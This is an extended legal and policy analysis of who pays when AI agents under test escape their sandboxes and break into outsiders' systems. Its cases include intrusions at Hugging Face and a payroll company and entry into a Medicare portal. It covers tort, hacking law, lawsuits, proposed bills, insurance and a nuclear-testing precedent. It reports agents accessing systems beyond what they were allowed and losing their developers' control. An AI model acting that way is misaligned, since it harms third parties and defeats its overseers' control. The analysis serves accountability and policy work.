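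If the payroll company were in Germany, though, its claim under the Directive would fail for three reasons. First, only natural persons, or those who take over a person's claim, such as an insurer, can claim. Second, they can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Third, a manufacturer has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. That defence fits the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

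The Directive might have helped a private person whose family photographs an agent had deleted, if the agent ran on a model already on sale. The developer would then argue that the version under test was a different product because it lacked the safeguards of the one on sale. The Commission also proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025, leaving those claims to national law.

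| Ground for the claim | Main obstacle for the payroll company | What it could recover if it won |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Much of its loss may be purely financial | Server repairs most easily, the rest less surely |
| Strict liability | The court may not class the test as abnormally dangerous | About the same as in negligence |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The developer did not intend the access | All $300,000 |
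| California's hacking law | The developer may not have known of the access | All $300,000, and possibly its lawyers' fees |
| American product liability | The developer never sold or distributed the model | Little beyond property damage |
| EU product liability | Companies cannot claim | Nothing |

The hacking laws cover the harmed company's losses but require knowledge that the developer may not have had. A negligence claim avoids that requirement but covers fewer of the losses. Under current law, the company's best course is probably to plead negligence, emphasize anything the agent changed or deleted, and add a hacking claim if the developer's records show that somebody had the required knowledge.

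### Developer, evaluator and cloud host

A separate evaluator often runs the test. In Anthropic's cases, Irregular's sandbox was open by mistake and Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where the model could look, so a jury could easily blame both companies.

Suppose a court put 60% of the blame on the developer, 30% on the evaluator and 10% on the payroll company for its exposed password. The payroll company would get $270,000 of its $300,000 loss. In California, wrongdoers who share the blame are each liable for all of the victim's recoverable economic loss, so the payroll company could collect the full $270,000 from the developer. The developer would then have to seek $90,000 from the evaluator, and would bear that loss itself if the evaluator were too small to pay.

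A developer that hires an evaluator as an independent contractor is not normally liable for the evaluator's carelessness. An old exception applies to work that carries a special danger unless someone takes special precautions, and hacking tests without safeguards seem a good example. The developer can also be liable for its own carelessness, such as supplying the model without checking the sandbox.

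The host of a server that agents pass through is in a stronger legal position. Neither Modal nor the customer whose application the agents took over created the danger. A host would be much easier to blame if it learned that an attack was coming from its servers and did nothing for a week.

Contracts between these companies can shift the cost of a claim from one to another. The evaluator might promise to repay the developer for any claim, or the developer might cap what the evaluator owes. Neither term binds the payroll company, which never signed anything. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, but that doesn't bind outside parties either. Blackburn's draft would go further by making terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable.

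A contract could even help the outside party. Dickinson Wright points out that under a law in force in nearly every American state, software can bind its user to a contract that no human has read. If an agent opens an account on a website and accepts terms that forbid intrusion, the website could sue the developer for breach of contract. It would not have to prove carelessness, and it could claim for purely financial loss. This claim would not be available where agents used somebody else's account, as they often did at Hugging Face.

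### Claims across borders

The result can depend on which country's law applies. European courts normally apply the law of the place where the damage occurred, and Australian courts do something similar. Australian law is more favourable to claims for financial loss than California law. In 1999 Australia's highest court allowed potato growers to recover lost export sales from a company that had supplied diseased seed to a neighbouring farm, even though the growers' own crops were healthy.

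Someone who wins a German judgment against a developer whose money is in California must get a Californian court to recognize it before they can collect. This is expensive for a $300,000 claim, and it makes seeking compensation for a wiki moderator's lost weekends hopeless.

A government evaluator can be hard to sue outside its own country. If AISI's agents harmed an American programmer, he could sue in Britain, which has allowed such claims against the government since 1947. He would struggle in American courts, where foreign states are largely immune from suit. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a man's claim that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because part of the wrong had taken place abroad.

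### Lawsuits and enforcement so far

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim but apparently doesn't intend to sue. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told POLITICO that he acted after Hugging Face indicated it would not sue and Nvidia agreed to buy the company, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Litigation is costly, and a victim may have good reasons to stay on good terms with a large AI developer. But if victims settle quietly or don't sue, courts never decide what reasonable care in a test requires.

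LASST was not hacked, as far as it knows, but it claims the right to sue because it spent its own staff time and money dealing with the incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. LASST wants a court to order OpenAI to keep its technology out of other people's computers. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The suit could fail on LASST's right to sue before a judge reaches the more interesting question of what OpenAI knew.

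Bonta's suit is the more serious of the two. It alleges unfair competition, partly through misleading statements about safety, and public nuisance, meaning interference with a right that a community shares. Public nuisance fits the problem fairly well because the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to hack anyone. The state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI can answer that the testing as a whole has high value. The state's better reply is that OpenAI could have run the same tests in a properly closed environment, so little of that value depended on the danger.

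California's complaint says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The larger figure counts losses of control, which may not all have been attacks on outsiders.

The state is seeking a court order, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is less than OpenAI spends in a day on searching its old records. The total could be far larger if a court counted differently, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a violation. The court order is the remedy that would change OpenAI's tests. None of these remedies would repay Hugging Face, because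 penalties go to the state and restitution covers only money or property that OpenAI obtained.

Most other state suits concern ChatGPT. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* counts at least eight, over harm to children and dangerous advice. Florida's suit, filed in June, also names Sam Altman as a defendant. Its grounds include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Dickinson Wright reports that Florida has since asked for an injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, which would also affect testing.

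An FTC official confirmed to Reuters at the end of September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Rieke thinks the agency's power over unfair or deceptive practices could apply to AI companies, with a focus on how the company behaved. When Bonta sued in mid-November, no court had yet decided whether OpenAI's tests had broken California law.

### Proposals to punish carelessness

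On 1 October Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would address the missing intent. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate rules for operators and developers. An operator would come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop an operator or developer.

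The rule for developers matters more in tests. A company that enters its model in a hacking exercise can hardly deny that it had reason to know the model could hack. The dispute would be over what counts as a reasonable safeguard when the tester has deliberately switched off the filters. A well-built sandbox should count, since otherwise the bill would penalize careful hacking tests as well as careless ones. The rule for operators is less clear. Software cannot be reckless, so a court would presumably have to decide whether the operator acted recklessly.

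RedState's opinion piece *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) objects that heavy liability would slow American companies in a race with China. It compares the proposal to making a car manufacturer pay for a robbery because the thieves drove off in one of its cars. The comparison has some force when a criminal misuses a released model, but it does not fit a test, where the developer itself runs the model and no criminal is involved. RedState also doubts that the bill will pass in this Congress, which seems right.

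Australia is considering something similar. One option in its review of the Medicare breach is an offence for a company whose model "engages in harmful conduct" when the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm", as Information Age quotes it. Australia already has an offence of this type for foreign bribery. A company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe, unless it can show it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The wording on AI leaves open whether the prosecution must prove that the company failed to take reasonable steps or the company must prove that it took them. The second would be far easier to enforce, since the company has the records.

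The proposal responds to a suspicion that the agent's entry into the Medicare portal broke no Australian law. Prime Minister Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges for that reason. The suspicion is probably correct for the main hacking offence. Australia's Criminal Code requires that a person intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised, and OpenAI did not know about the access until August. The offence also covers only data behind some kind of access control, and the agent got in through a public page without a password. A court may attribute intention to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated an offence, but a prosecutor would need evidence of that culture. OpenAI may still have acted unlawfully in other respects. The government could sue for the cost of the repair, though nobody has tested whether it would win.

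### Should a careful developer pay as well?

The law professor Gabriel Weil made the best-known case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He thinks courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced models as abnormally dangerous. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the developer skipped a particular precaution. It is unlikely to ask whether the developer should have done more safety research, or whether it should have run the model at all. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if it was careful, so it has to consider those questions itself.

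Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, to cover the risk of disasters too large for any developer to pay for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each run of a test has a one-in-1,000 chance of an intrusion like the one at the payroll company and a one-in-ten-million chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The risk of disaster adds $100,000 of expected harm to every run. No court could collect $1 trillion, so Weil would have courts charge for that risk when the smaller accident happens. That accident happens once per 1,000 runs on average, so each time the developer would owe 1,000 times $100,000, or $100 million, in punitive damages on top of the $300,000.

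American law makes this difficult. Punitive damages usually require malice or something close to it, and Weil accepts that courts or legislatures would have to drop that condition. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few awards of more than about nine times the victim's loss would be constitutional, and this one is more than 300 times that loss. The award also depends heavily on the chance of disaster, which nobody knows. If that chance is one in a hundred million, the punitive award falls to $10 million.

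One objection to strict liability is that it would deter useful tests. Suppose a test has an expected cost to outsiders of $200,000 even after the developer takes every reasonable precaution. The test is worth $150,000 to the developer and another $100,000 to the public, which learns about a danger. It does more good than harm, but the developer will cancel it if it has to pay for all the harm and gets only its own share of the benefit. Under a negligence rule, the developer would not be liable because it took reasonable precautions, so it would run the test. But it would also run a test that had the same costs and no public benefit, which would do $50,000 more harm than good. Under strict liability, a government that wants the findings could pay for them, so that the useful test goes ahead and the harmful one is still discouraged. Developers can also avoid most of the liability by running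 tests on a closed network.

The worst cases of 2026 all involved an avoidable lapse, such as the unnoticed connection or the decision to let a run continue after the alert of 27 June. That is an argument for relying on negligence alone, but finding those lapses took months of investigation and the developers' own records. A payroll company with a $300,000 claim might spend that much on lawyers and experts before it could prove a lapse.

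Strict liability also gives developers a reason not to search old runs, since they would have to pay for any harm they discovered. Haykel discusses the opposite approach, in which a developer gets immunity from liability in return for audits and disclosure. That would encourage openness, but victims would have to seek compensation elsewhere. Heavier penalties for hiding incidents, as with late notice, would preserve the victim's claim against the developer.

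The argument for strict liability is strongest for the ordinary costs of an intrusion. The developer chose to run the test and can best judge how to contain it, whereas the payroll company had no say and could do little to protect itself except keep its passwords safe. The punitive damages Weil proposes are harder to defend while the odds of a disaster can only be guessed.

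## How can compensation be secured for harm larger than a developer can pay?

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court might award. If a developer were judgment-proof, some victims of a very large accident would go unpaid. The developer would also have too little reason to prevent the accident, as Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing outsiders a $100 billion loss, and that the developer could pay $10 billion before going bankrupt. The expected loss is $10 million, but the developer faces only $1 million of it. A $3 million precaution would halve the risk. It is worth buying because it would reduce society's expected loss by $5 million, but a developer that considers only its own money will refuse, since its own expected loss would fall by only $500,000.

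The same developer will also run too many tests. If the test is worth $4 million to the developer and nothing to anyone else, the developer gains by running it, even though the expected harm far exceeds that benefit.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule. Suppose the precaution costs only $800,000. Under strict liability, it still saves the developer only $500,000, so the developer won't take it. Under negligence, taking it removes the developer's whole $1 million of expected liability, so the developer will. Strict liability may therefore be better for an ordinary intrusion but weaker than negligence for a disaster, provided that courts can tell which precautions a developer should have taken.

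Some frontier developers are rich enough to pay for a lot of harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers a $20 billion claim, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could pay it. Start-ups such as Anthropic had much less for a court to seize, because most of their value lay in software and staff. Anthropic's annualised revenue has since grown to more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to Reuters. But a developer can't rely on a high valuation to pay for a disaster, because investors would pull out just when it needed their money. Evaluators are mostly far smaller, and some could go bankrupt over a loss that a large developer could easily pay.

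### What each remedy does to incentives

The table applies the main remedies to the $100 billion example, under strict liability and with insurance sold at the expected cost of claims.

| Remedy | How it works | What the $3 million precaution saves the developer |
|---|---|---|
| None | The developer pays until it is bankrupt | $0.5 million |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer covers the full $100 billion | $5 million if the insurer can verify the precaution and lower the premium; otherwise nothing |
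| Bond | The developer deposits $10 billion before the test | $0.5 million |
| Industry pool | Ten developers each promise $10 billion towards any member's accident | $0.5 million, plus $4.5 million for the other nine |
| State guarantee | Taxpayers cover the $90 billion that the developer can't pay | $0.5 million if the guarantee is free; $5 million if its price follows the risk |
| No-fault fund | A flat levy pays victims, who give up their claims against the developer | Nothing |
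| Higher damages after small accidents | Courts charge for the risk of disaster when a lesser accident happens | Up to $5 million, if the precaution also halves the number of small accidents |

Insurance has to be compulsory because a developer in this position has little reason to buy it. Nine-tenths of the $10 million premium would pay for losses that the developer would never have covered itself. Once the developer is insured, its incentives depend on what the insurer can check. An inspector can easily find out whether a sandbox has an internet connection, but not whether tired staff would stop a run after an alert at night. If the premium is the same whether or not the developer takes a precaution, full insurance gives it less reason to take that precaution than no insurance would, because it no longer risks even its own $10 billion. Insurers can reduce this problem by making the developer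 pay the first part of any loss, or by refusing claims that result from gross negligence.

The larger difficulty is that nobody sells $100 billion of cover. With a $20 billion policy and $10 billion of its own money, the developer would save $1.5 million by taking the precaution, which is still too little to justify the precaution's cost.

A bond guarantees that the money exists, so the developer can't pay it out to shareholders or run the test through a subsidiary with no assets. But it doesn't cover losses above the deposit, and it can shut out firms unnecessarily. Shavell points out that any rule requiring a minimum level of assets can do this, since a firm may be able to pay the *expected* cost of its activity but not the cost of the worst case. Many developers could afford $10 million for the example test, but hardly any could deposit $100 billion. Bonds make more sense for smaller sums,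 such as a few million dollars from an evaluator before it runs a hacking test.

In an industry pool, the other members would gain $4.5 million from a $3 million precaution, so they have good reason to insist that the developer take it, or even to pay for it. But they need to know what the developer is doing, and developers don't like showing their tests to rivals. One mistake could also affect several members at once, as Irregular's did, and those members would then all need help when they were supposed to be covering one another's losses.

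A free state guarantee ensures that victims are compensated but doesn't make the developer more careful. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that a government can't credibly promise to abandon the victims of a major disaster, so it already provides a guarantee and might as well charge for it. He would charge developers a fee for each training run, which is $9 million in the paper's example. A regular survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. The government could leave out a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

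The proposal creates the right incentive, but the accuracy of the fee depends on how well the experts understand the risk. If they wrongly put the chance of disaster at one in 100,000, the fee falls to $900,000 and the precaution no longer pays for itself. A fee charged per training run would also not cover evaluations, including the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

A no-fault fund pays victims without asking them to prove that anyone was careless. Haykel calls this approach the "net" and values its speed. Trout considers national compensation funds the worst form of insurance at encouraging care. Trout's example is an American oil-spill fund financed mainly by a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful oil company pays the same rate as a careless one. Much of this problem disappears if the fund can reclaim its payments from the company responsible, as the oil-spill fund often can,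 up to a limit.

Weil's proposed punitive damages would be unmanageably large here unless small accidents were common. If one test in 1,000 caused a small accident, a court would have to award $9 billion to recover the missing $9 million per test, which is nearly enough to bankrupt the developer. Trout adds that courts would estimate the odds inconsistently and that a developer might get better value from good lawyers than from safety work.

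A regulator could also order the developer to take the $3 million precaution. This works well for precautions the regulator knows about. But the developer would still not pay for the remaining $5 million of expected harm, so it would keep running tests that do more harm than good.

### How the United States insures nuclear power

In the 1950s, American electricity companies would not build nuclear plants without protection from enormous claims, and insurers would offer only about $60 million per plant. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to get the plants built and make some money available to the public after an accident. The government promised up to $500 million on top of the private insurance. Congress later replaced that promise with payments from the industry, and in 2024 it extended the Act for another 40 years.

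The first layer is now $500 million of private insurance for each large plant site, from the specialist insurer American Nuclear Insurers. Trout reports that the insurer employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and uses the results to set premiums.

The second layer is a pool that reactor owners pay into only after an accident. If damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts this layer at about $13 billion. An inflation adjustment in 2023 raised it to roughly $15 billion, with about 95 reactors taking part. Owners pay no more than about $25 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the full amount would take over six years.

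The operator's liability ends at that total, about $16 billion. The Act doesn't guarantee payment for harm beyond it, although *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the government as covering a third layer. The Act commits Congress to deciding how to provide full compensation, so victims would depend on a future vote.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was the main test of the scheme. Part of a reactor core melted, though little radiation escaped. Within days, the insurers opened a local office and gave evacuated families money for living expenses. They later paid for lost wages and settled claims from residents and businesses. The last lawsuits ended in 2003. The insurers spent about $71 million in total, including legal costs. This was less than the first layer, which was $140 million at the time, so the owners of other reactors paid nothing.

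The scheme therefore paid modest claims quickly, but no accident has tested its upper layers. The operator of the Fukushima plant has paid more than ¥10 trillion (well over $60 billion) in compensation for the 2011 disaster, several times the American limit. Japanese law did not cap the operator's liability, but the state still had to keep the company solvent so that it could pay.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits Price-Anderson with helping the nuclear industry grow while keeping companies accountable, and notes that the government has made a modest profit from it. The profit is weak evidence that the government charged enough, because any insurer of rare disasters makes money until one happens. The fees were also crude. According to Trout, the government based them on each plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more safely.

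### Would the same scheme work for AI?

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, even if it had been careful, so victims would not have to sue several companies. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also describes civilian nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI, but notes that the sources and likelihood of an AI disaster are less clear.

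Critics say such a cap subsidises risk because others bear the losses above it. Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what a company pays. A cap well above the developer's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would make the developer bear more of the loss. In the earlier example, a $50 billion cap backed by $50 billion of insurance would raise the precaution's value to the developer from $500,000 to $2.5 million, as long as the premium reflected the precaution.

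His reply works for a company that would otherwise go bankrupt, but not for one with $300 billion in assets, for which a $50 billion cap would be a real subsidy. Lawmakers could address this by tying the cap to each company's wealth, or by removing it for companies that had been reckless. Capping liability at whatever insurers offer would be much harder to defend, because that amount depends on how much risk insurers are willing to take on, not on how much harm is possible.

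Another objection is that insurers have no history of AI disasters to base prices on. Panellists at the Washington discussion Keith reported said that AI changes too quickly to price easily, and that different companies' systems may share weaknesses. Insurers had no history of reactor accidents in 1957 either. Trout expects AI insurers to do what nuclear insurers do, which is to study how accidents could happen instead of relying on past claims. But a reactor changes little for decades, so an engineer who inspects it this year learns something useful about next year. The model in a frontier test may be a few weeks old, and its successor may find ways out of the same sandbox.

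The scheme also needs to define an accident. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over which AI incidents would qualify for cover and how much cover each should have. Price-Anderson, the nuclear precedent, makes claims easier after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" by making operators give up most of their legal defences, but regulators decided that Three Mile Island did not qualify. The Hugging Face intrusion would cause a similar argument over whether it could easily have become a catastrophe.

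In his later article, Trout proposes requiring only the few frontier developers to insure, for at least about $2 billion each, against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. They could not use a captive, an insurer owned by the one firm it covers, because it would do little to change that firm's behaviour. He suggests encouraging the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threatening to make the insurance industry form a pool if they don't. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has a professional interest in the idea, although his employer did not fund the article.

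A $2 billion policy would cover only 2% of the loss in the example, so the insurer could do more good by inspecting tests than by paying claims. The nuclear industry's own safety institute shows how powerful such inspections can be. Trout describes how, after a company's chief executive ignored warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and regulator, which led to his dismissal. An AI mutual would need equally free access to its members' tests and a regulator willing to act on its findings.

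### What do insurers cover now?

Ordinary insurance works best when losses are accidental, their likely size can be measured and the worst case is limited. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) uses similar conditions, which date back to 1982, to sort AI risks into those that insurers expressly cover, those that older policies may cover without mentioning AI, and those that policies exclude. An AI system's escape from a test can violate several of these conditions. The worst case is unknown, and an insurer may doubt that a loss was accidental if the developer restarted the test after a warning.

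Trout wrote in 2025 that very few policies mentioned AI-specific risks. Brokers expected existing insurance to pay for most of the harm seen by then, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright claims. Insurers have since been adding exclusions. The ones he cites include new wording on generative AI from Verisk, which drafts standard policy terms for American insurers. He considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

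It is doubtful that the usual policies cover a test that reaches strangers:

- Technology errors-and-omissions insurance mainly covers faulty products and services, and an internal test is neither.
- General liability insurance covers injury and damage to physical property, and its standard American wording says that data is not physical property.
- Cyber insurance mostly covers attacks on the policyholder. Trout notes that some policies might pay if a carelessly built agent made somebody else's data breach worse, but he calls this unusual.

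A developer might still win a coverage dispute with its insurer, since courts tend to read unclear policies in the customer's favour, but an outside party can't rely on that. Specific cover would also be expensive. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at 6–10% of the maximum payout, or $12–20 million for a $200 million policy. He thinks most insurers would refuse to cover much more than $500 million.

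The victim's own insurance may be more useful. A payroll company with a cyber policy could probably claim for investigation and repairs, and its insurer could then try to recover the money from the developer. If the insurer decides that suing isn't worth the trouble, it bears the cost and eventually passes it on to its customers through higher premiums. The German wiki's moderator is unlikely to have such a policy.

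### Small claims need a different solution

None of the known incidents in 2026 caused losses close to what a large developer could pay. Most outside parties spent a few days reading a notice, searching logs, changing passwords and perhaps hiring a specialist. Some will have done this work needlessly, because OpenAI prefers to "err on the side of notification" (quoted in The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*). These outside parties go unpaid because claiming would cost more than they lost, so billions of dollars in insurance would not help them.

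A developer could use a simple claims procedure to pay the organisations it notifies. It would send a claim form with each notice and pay a fixed sum, say $5,000, to any organisation that confirmed it had investigated. Larger claims would need invoices or a record of staff hours. Claimants would not have to prove that the developer had been careless, and accepting the money would not prevent them from suing over further losses. If 100 organisations claimed an average of $20,000 each, the total would be $2 million, about what OpenAI spends on four days of its own review.

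The insurers at Three Mile Island did something similar when they paid evacuees before anyone had established fault. Unlike those insurers, a developer would have an incentive to hide intrusions, because every notice it sent would cost it money. Hiding one would therefore have to cost it much more. People who discover an intrusion themselves, like the wiki's moderator, should be able to claim without a notice, and someone independent should settle disputes.

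### What have developers given the people affected?

Hugging Face asked for help with future defence instead of cash. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said after meeting OpenAI's executives in late July that he had asked them to release the full records of what the agents did. He said he had also asked for $100 million of computing power to help Hugging Face's community build tools against cyberattacks, according to Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026).

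A week later Delangue said only that the two companies were having good talks. According to iXBT's *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian article relaying a CNN interview, he thought a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for long lawsuits against the largest AI developers. OpenAI could therefore expect that Hugging Face, its best-known victim, would not sue even if OpenAI gave it nothing.

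Computing power is worth less to a victim than the same amount in cash because it can't pay for forensic specialists or staff overtime. A developer with spare capacity can also provide it for less than its list price. In this case, the computing power was meant for a wider community. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) describes the request as treating the attack as a problem for the whole field, not one company's failure. Supporting that community may be a good use of $100 million, but it would not compensate the Modal customer or the user whose private file the agents downloaded.

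Developers have also offered security help. Anthropic worked on repairs with the organisations its models had entered, and OpenAI offered Services Australia supporting evidence, according to Information Age. This help reduces a victim's costs, and for an organisation without specialists it may be worth more than a small payment. It does not cover the work the victim has already done, and the developer decides how much to give.

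Neither company mentions a cash payment to an outside party in its public statements on these cases. The Straits Times report on OpenAI's apology at the Australian hearing mentioned no offer to pay for the government's repairs. The companies may have settled privately, since a victim that wants to avoid publicity may prefer to. Later victims couldn't use a private settlement to work out what to ask for.

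## How did warnings and compensation work for people exposed to nuclear weapons tests?

Governments have far more experience than AI developers with tests that harm outsiders and with deciding how to compensate them. Between 1945 and 1980, five countries exploded about 500 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Radioactive debris from the explosions, known as fallout, landed on people who had no say in the tests. The best-documented case is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The United States administered the islands as a United Nations trust territory, so the government running the test was also responsible for the people it endangered.

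In *Castle Bravo*, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) describe in detail the decisions made by the military and civilian task force in charge. One worked for the laboratory that designed the bomb and the other for a Pentagon agency concerned with such weapons, and they often defend the testers, so their criticisms of the task force are more credible.

### What the testers got wrong

Bravo exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, or 15 megatons. The designers had predicted five or six megatons, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, because they wrongly thought that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. But the task force had also asked for an upper limit, and on 18 February Los Alamos told it that 15 megatons was possible. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached inhabited islands even at the predicted yield, since a seven-megaton test later in the series produced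 a cloud of broadly similar size.

The more serious mistake was about where the debris would go. After a 10-megaton test in 1952, scientists could account for only about 5% of the debris. One theory was that large explosions carried most of their debris into the stratosphere, where it stayed until it was fairly harmless. At a meeting in December 1953, scientists acknowledged that no instrument had been in place to measure the debris if it had come down. The planners did not rely entirely on the theory, but they expected anything falling from that height to take more than 12 hours to land and to be weak and scattered by then.

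Bravo's forecasters added safety margins by assuming that fallout would last twice as long as past experience suggested, counting smaller particles and widening the predicted path. These margins weren't enough, because the forecasters treated the source as a column 15 miles wide. The top of the cloud spread to about 100 miles, so the forecast left out most of it.

The declared danger area was a rectangle of about 335 by 150 miles. Its main purpose was to stop foreign observers from measuring the bombs. An early version would have cut the people of Rongelap Atoll off from a neighbouring atoll where they fished and gathered breadfruit. The US Navy decided the islanders were no threat to security and moved the boundary west, which left both atolls just outside the area. Because of the radiation risk, the task force also searched a separate wedge of ocean extending 500 miles from the bomb in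 the direction the wind was expected to carry the debris.

*The Bravo Accident* describes how the task force downgraded the weather outlook to "unfavorable" at the midnight briefing before the test and, because of the uncertainty, sent its ships 50 miles further out to sea. Forecasters thought low winds might blow towards Rongelap and nearby Rongerik, but they expected debris to take 12 to 15 hours to get there and to have decayed to safe levels by then. The task force went ahead with the test at 6:45 a.m. without moving the islanders.

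The test could have been postponed, though orders from Washington had already limited the choice of day. They forbade a test before 1 March, but the bomb was ready by 27 February, when the winds were somewhat better. Alvin Graves, the scientific director, wrote afterwards that he would rather prepare a test and wait for suitable weather than schedule it for a date.

### Two days on Rongelap

White powder began to fall on Rongelap within about five hours of the detonation. The island's leaders had heard in February that tests were coming, but nobody had told the islanders what to do about fallout. Jabwe, the local health practitioner, closed the wells and cisterns on his own initiative and told people not to drink the water.

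The first measured warning came from Rongerik, where 28 American servicemen ran a weather station. Eight hours after the explosion, an automatic radiation recorder there went past the top of its scale. The men had no training in interpreting its readings. Their message took more than an hour to reach the right person on the command ship, and the commanders then doubted it because a survey aircraft had reported no contamination in the area. The aircraft had changed its route and never passed near Rongerik.

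A second aircraft confirmed the contamination that evening. The commanders asked for two flights to check the inhabited islands, but the orders sat in the ship's radio room for about 12 hours. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that by 9 p.m. the task force had enough information to know that both atolls needed evacuating. It had no plan for night-time surveys, and the navy's Pacific command had declined to keep ships on standby for an evacuation.

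The servicemen left Rongerik on the second day, and the last people on Rongelap boarded a ship on the third, almost 53 hours after the explosion. By early estimates, they had received about 33 times the radiation dose the task force normally allowed its own staff. Many had burns on their skin, and most of the children under ten later developed thyroid nodules.

The task force evacuated a third atoll, Utirik, on the fourth day but left some 400 people on Ailuk, further south. Two ships were available, and moving the islanders promptly could have cut their lifetime dose by about two-thirds, although the Utirik evacuation had shown that taking people off over a reef was dangerous. The commanders judged the expected dose acceptable because it was below the limit for aircrews who flew through the clouds to take samples. Kunkle and Ristvet point out that those crews were volunteers who had been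 taught about the risk. The people of Ailuk had not volunteered, and they could also swallow fallout with their food and water.

### The boat outside the line

The *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese tuna boat with a crew of 23, was fishing about 25 miles outside the published danger area when the fallout reached it. Aircraft searching for ships before the test had not spotted the boat. The crew sailed home sick, and the task force learned about them from press reports on 16 March.

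The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. American doctors blamed his treatment, which included 73 transfusions of blood and plasma, and some of the task force's medical staff agreed. Even if they were right, he needed the treatment only because the test had exposed him to radiation.

Joint Task Force Seven later told the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the bomb programme, that it had been necessary to enlarge the danger area after the Bravo test. The new area extended 450 nautical miles from the test site in most directions and was at least eight times the size of the original. The change protected crews during the later tests in the series, but it did not protect people who lived on islands inside the area.

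Secrecy made it harder to learn from the accident. The commission first planned to say nothing in public about the evacuation unless forced to, and Graves objected that this would look furtive. On 31 March its chairman, Lewis Strauss, blamed the accident on an unexpected change in the wind. The task force's weather officers complained that this unfairly made them look bad, and Graves and the task force's commander found in a memorandum that the forecast error had been well within the normal range. Anyone who believed Strauss would have concluded that the next test needed a better forecast, when the problem was the width of the cloud. American officials were also reluctant to tell Japanese doctors exactly what the ash contained, because its composition would reveal part of the bomb's design.

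### A payment without liability

In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million. It called the payment *ex gratia*, meaning a gift made without legal duty, and Japan accepted it as a full settlement. Most of the money went to the fishing industry, which had lost sales because people were afraid to eat tuna. The crew members received roughly $5,500 each.

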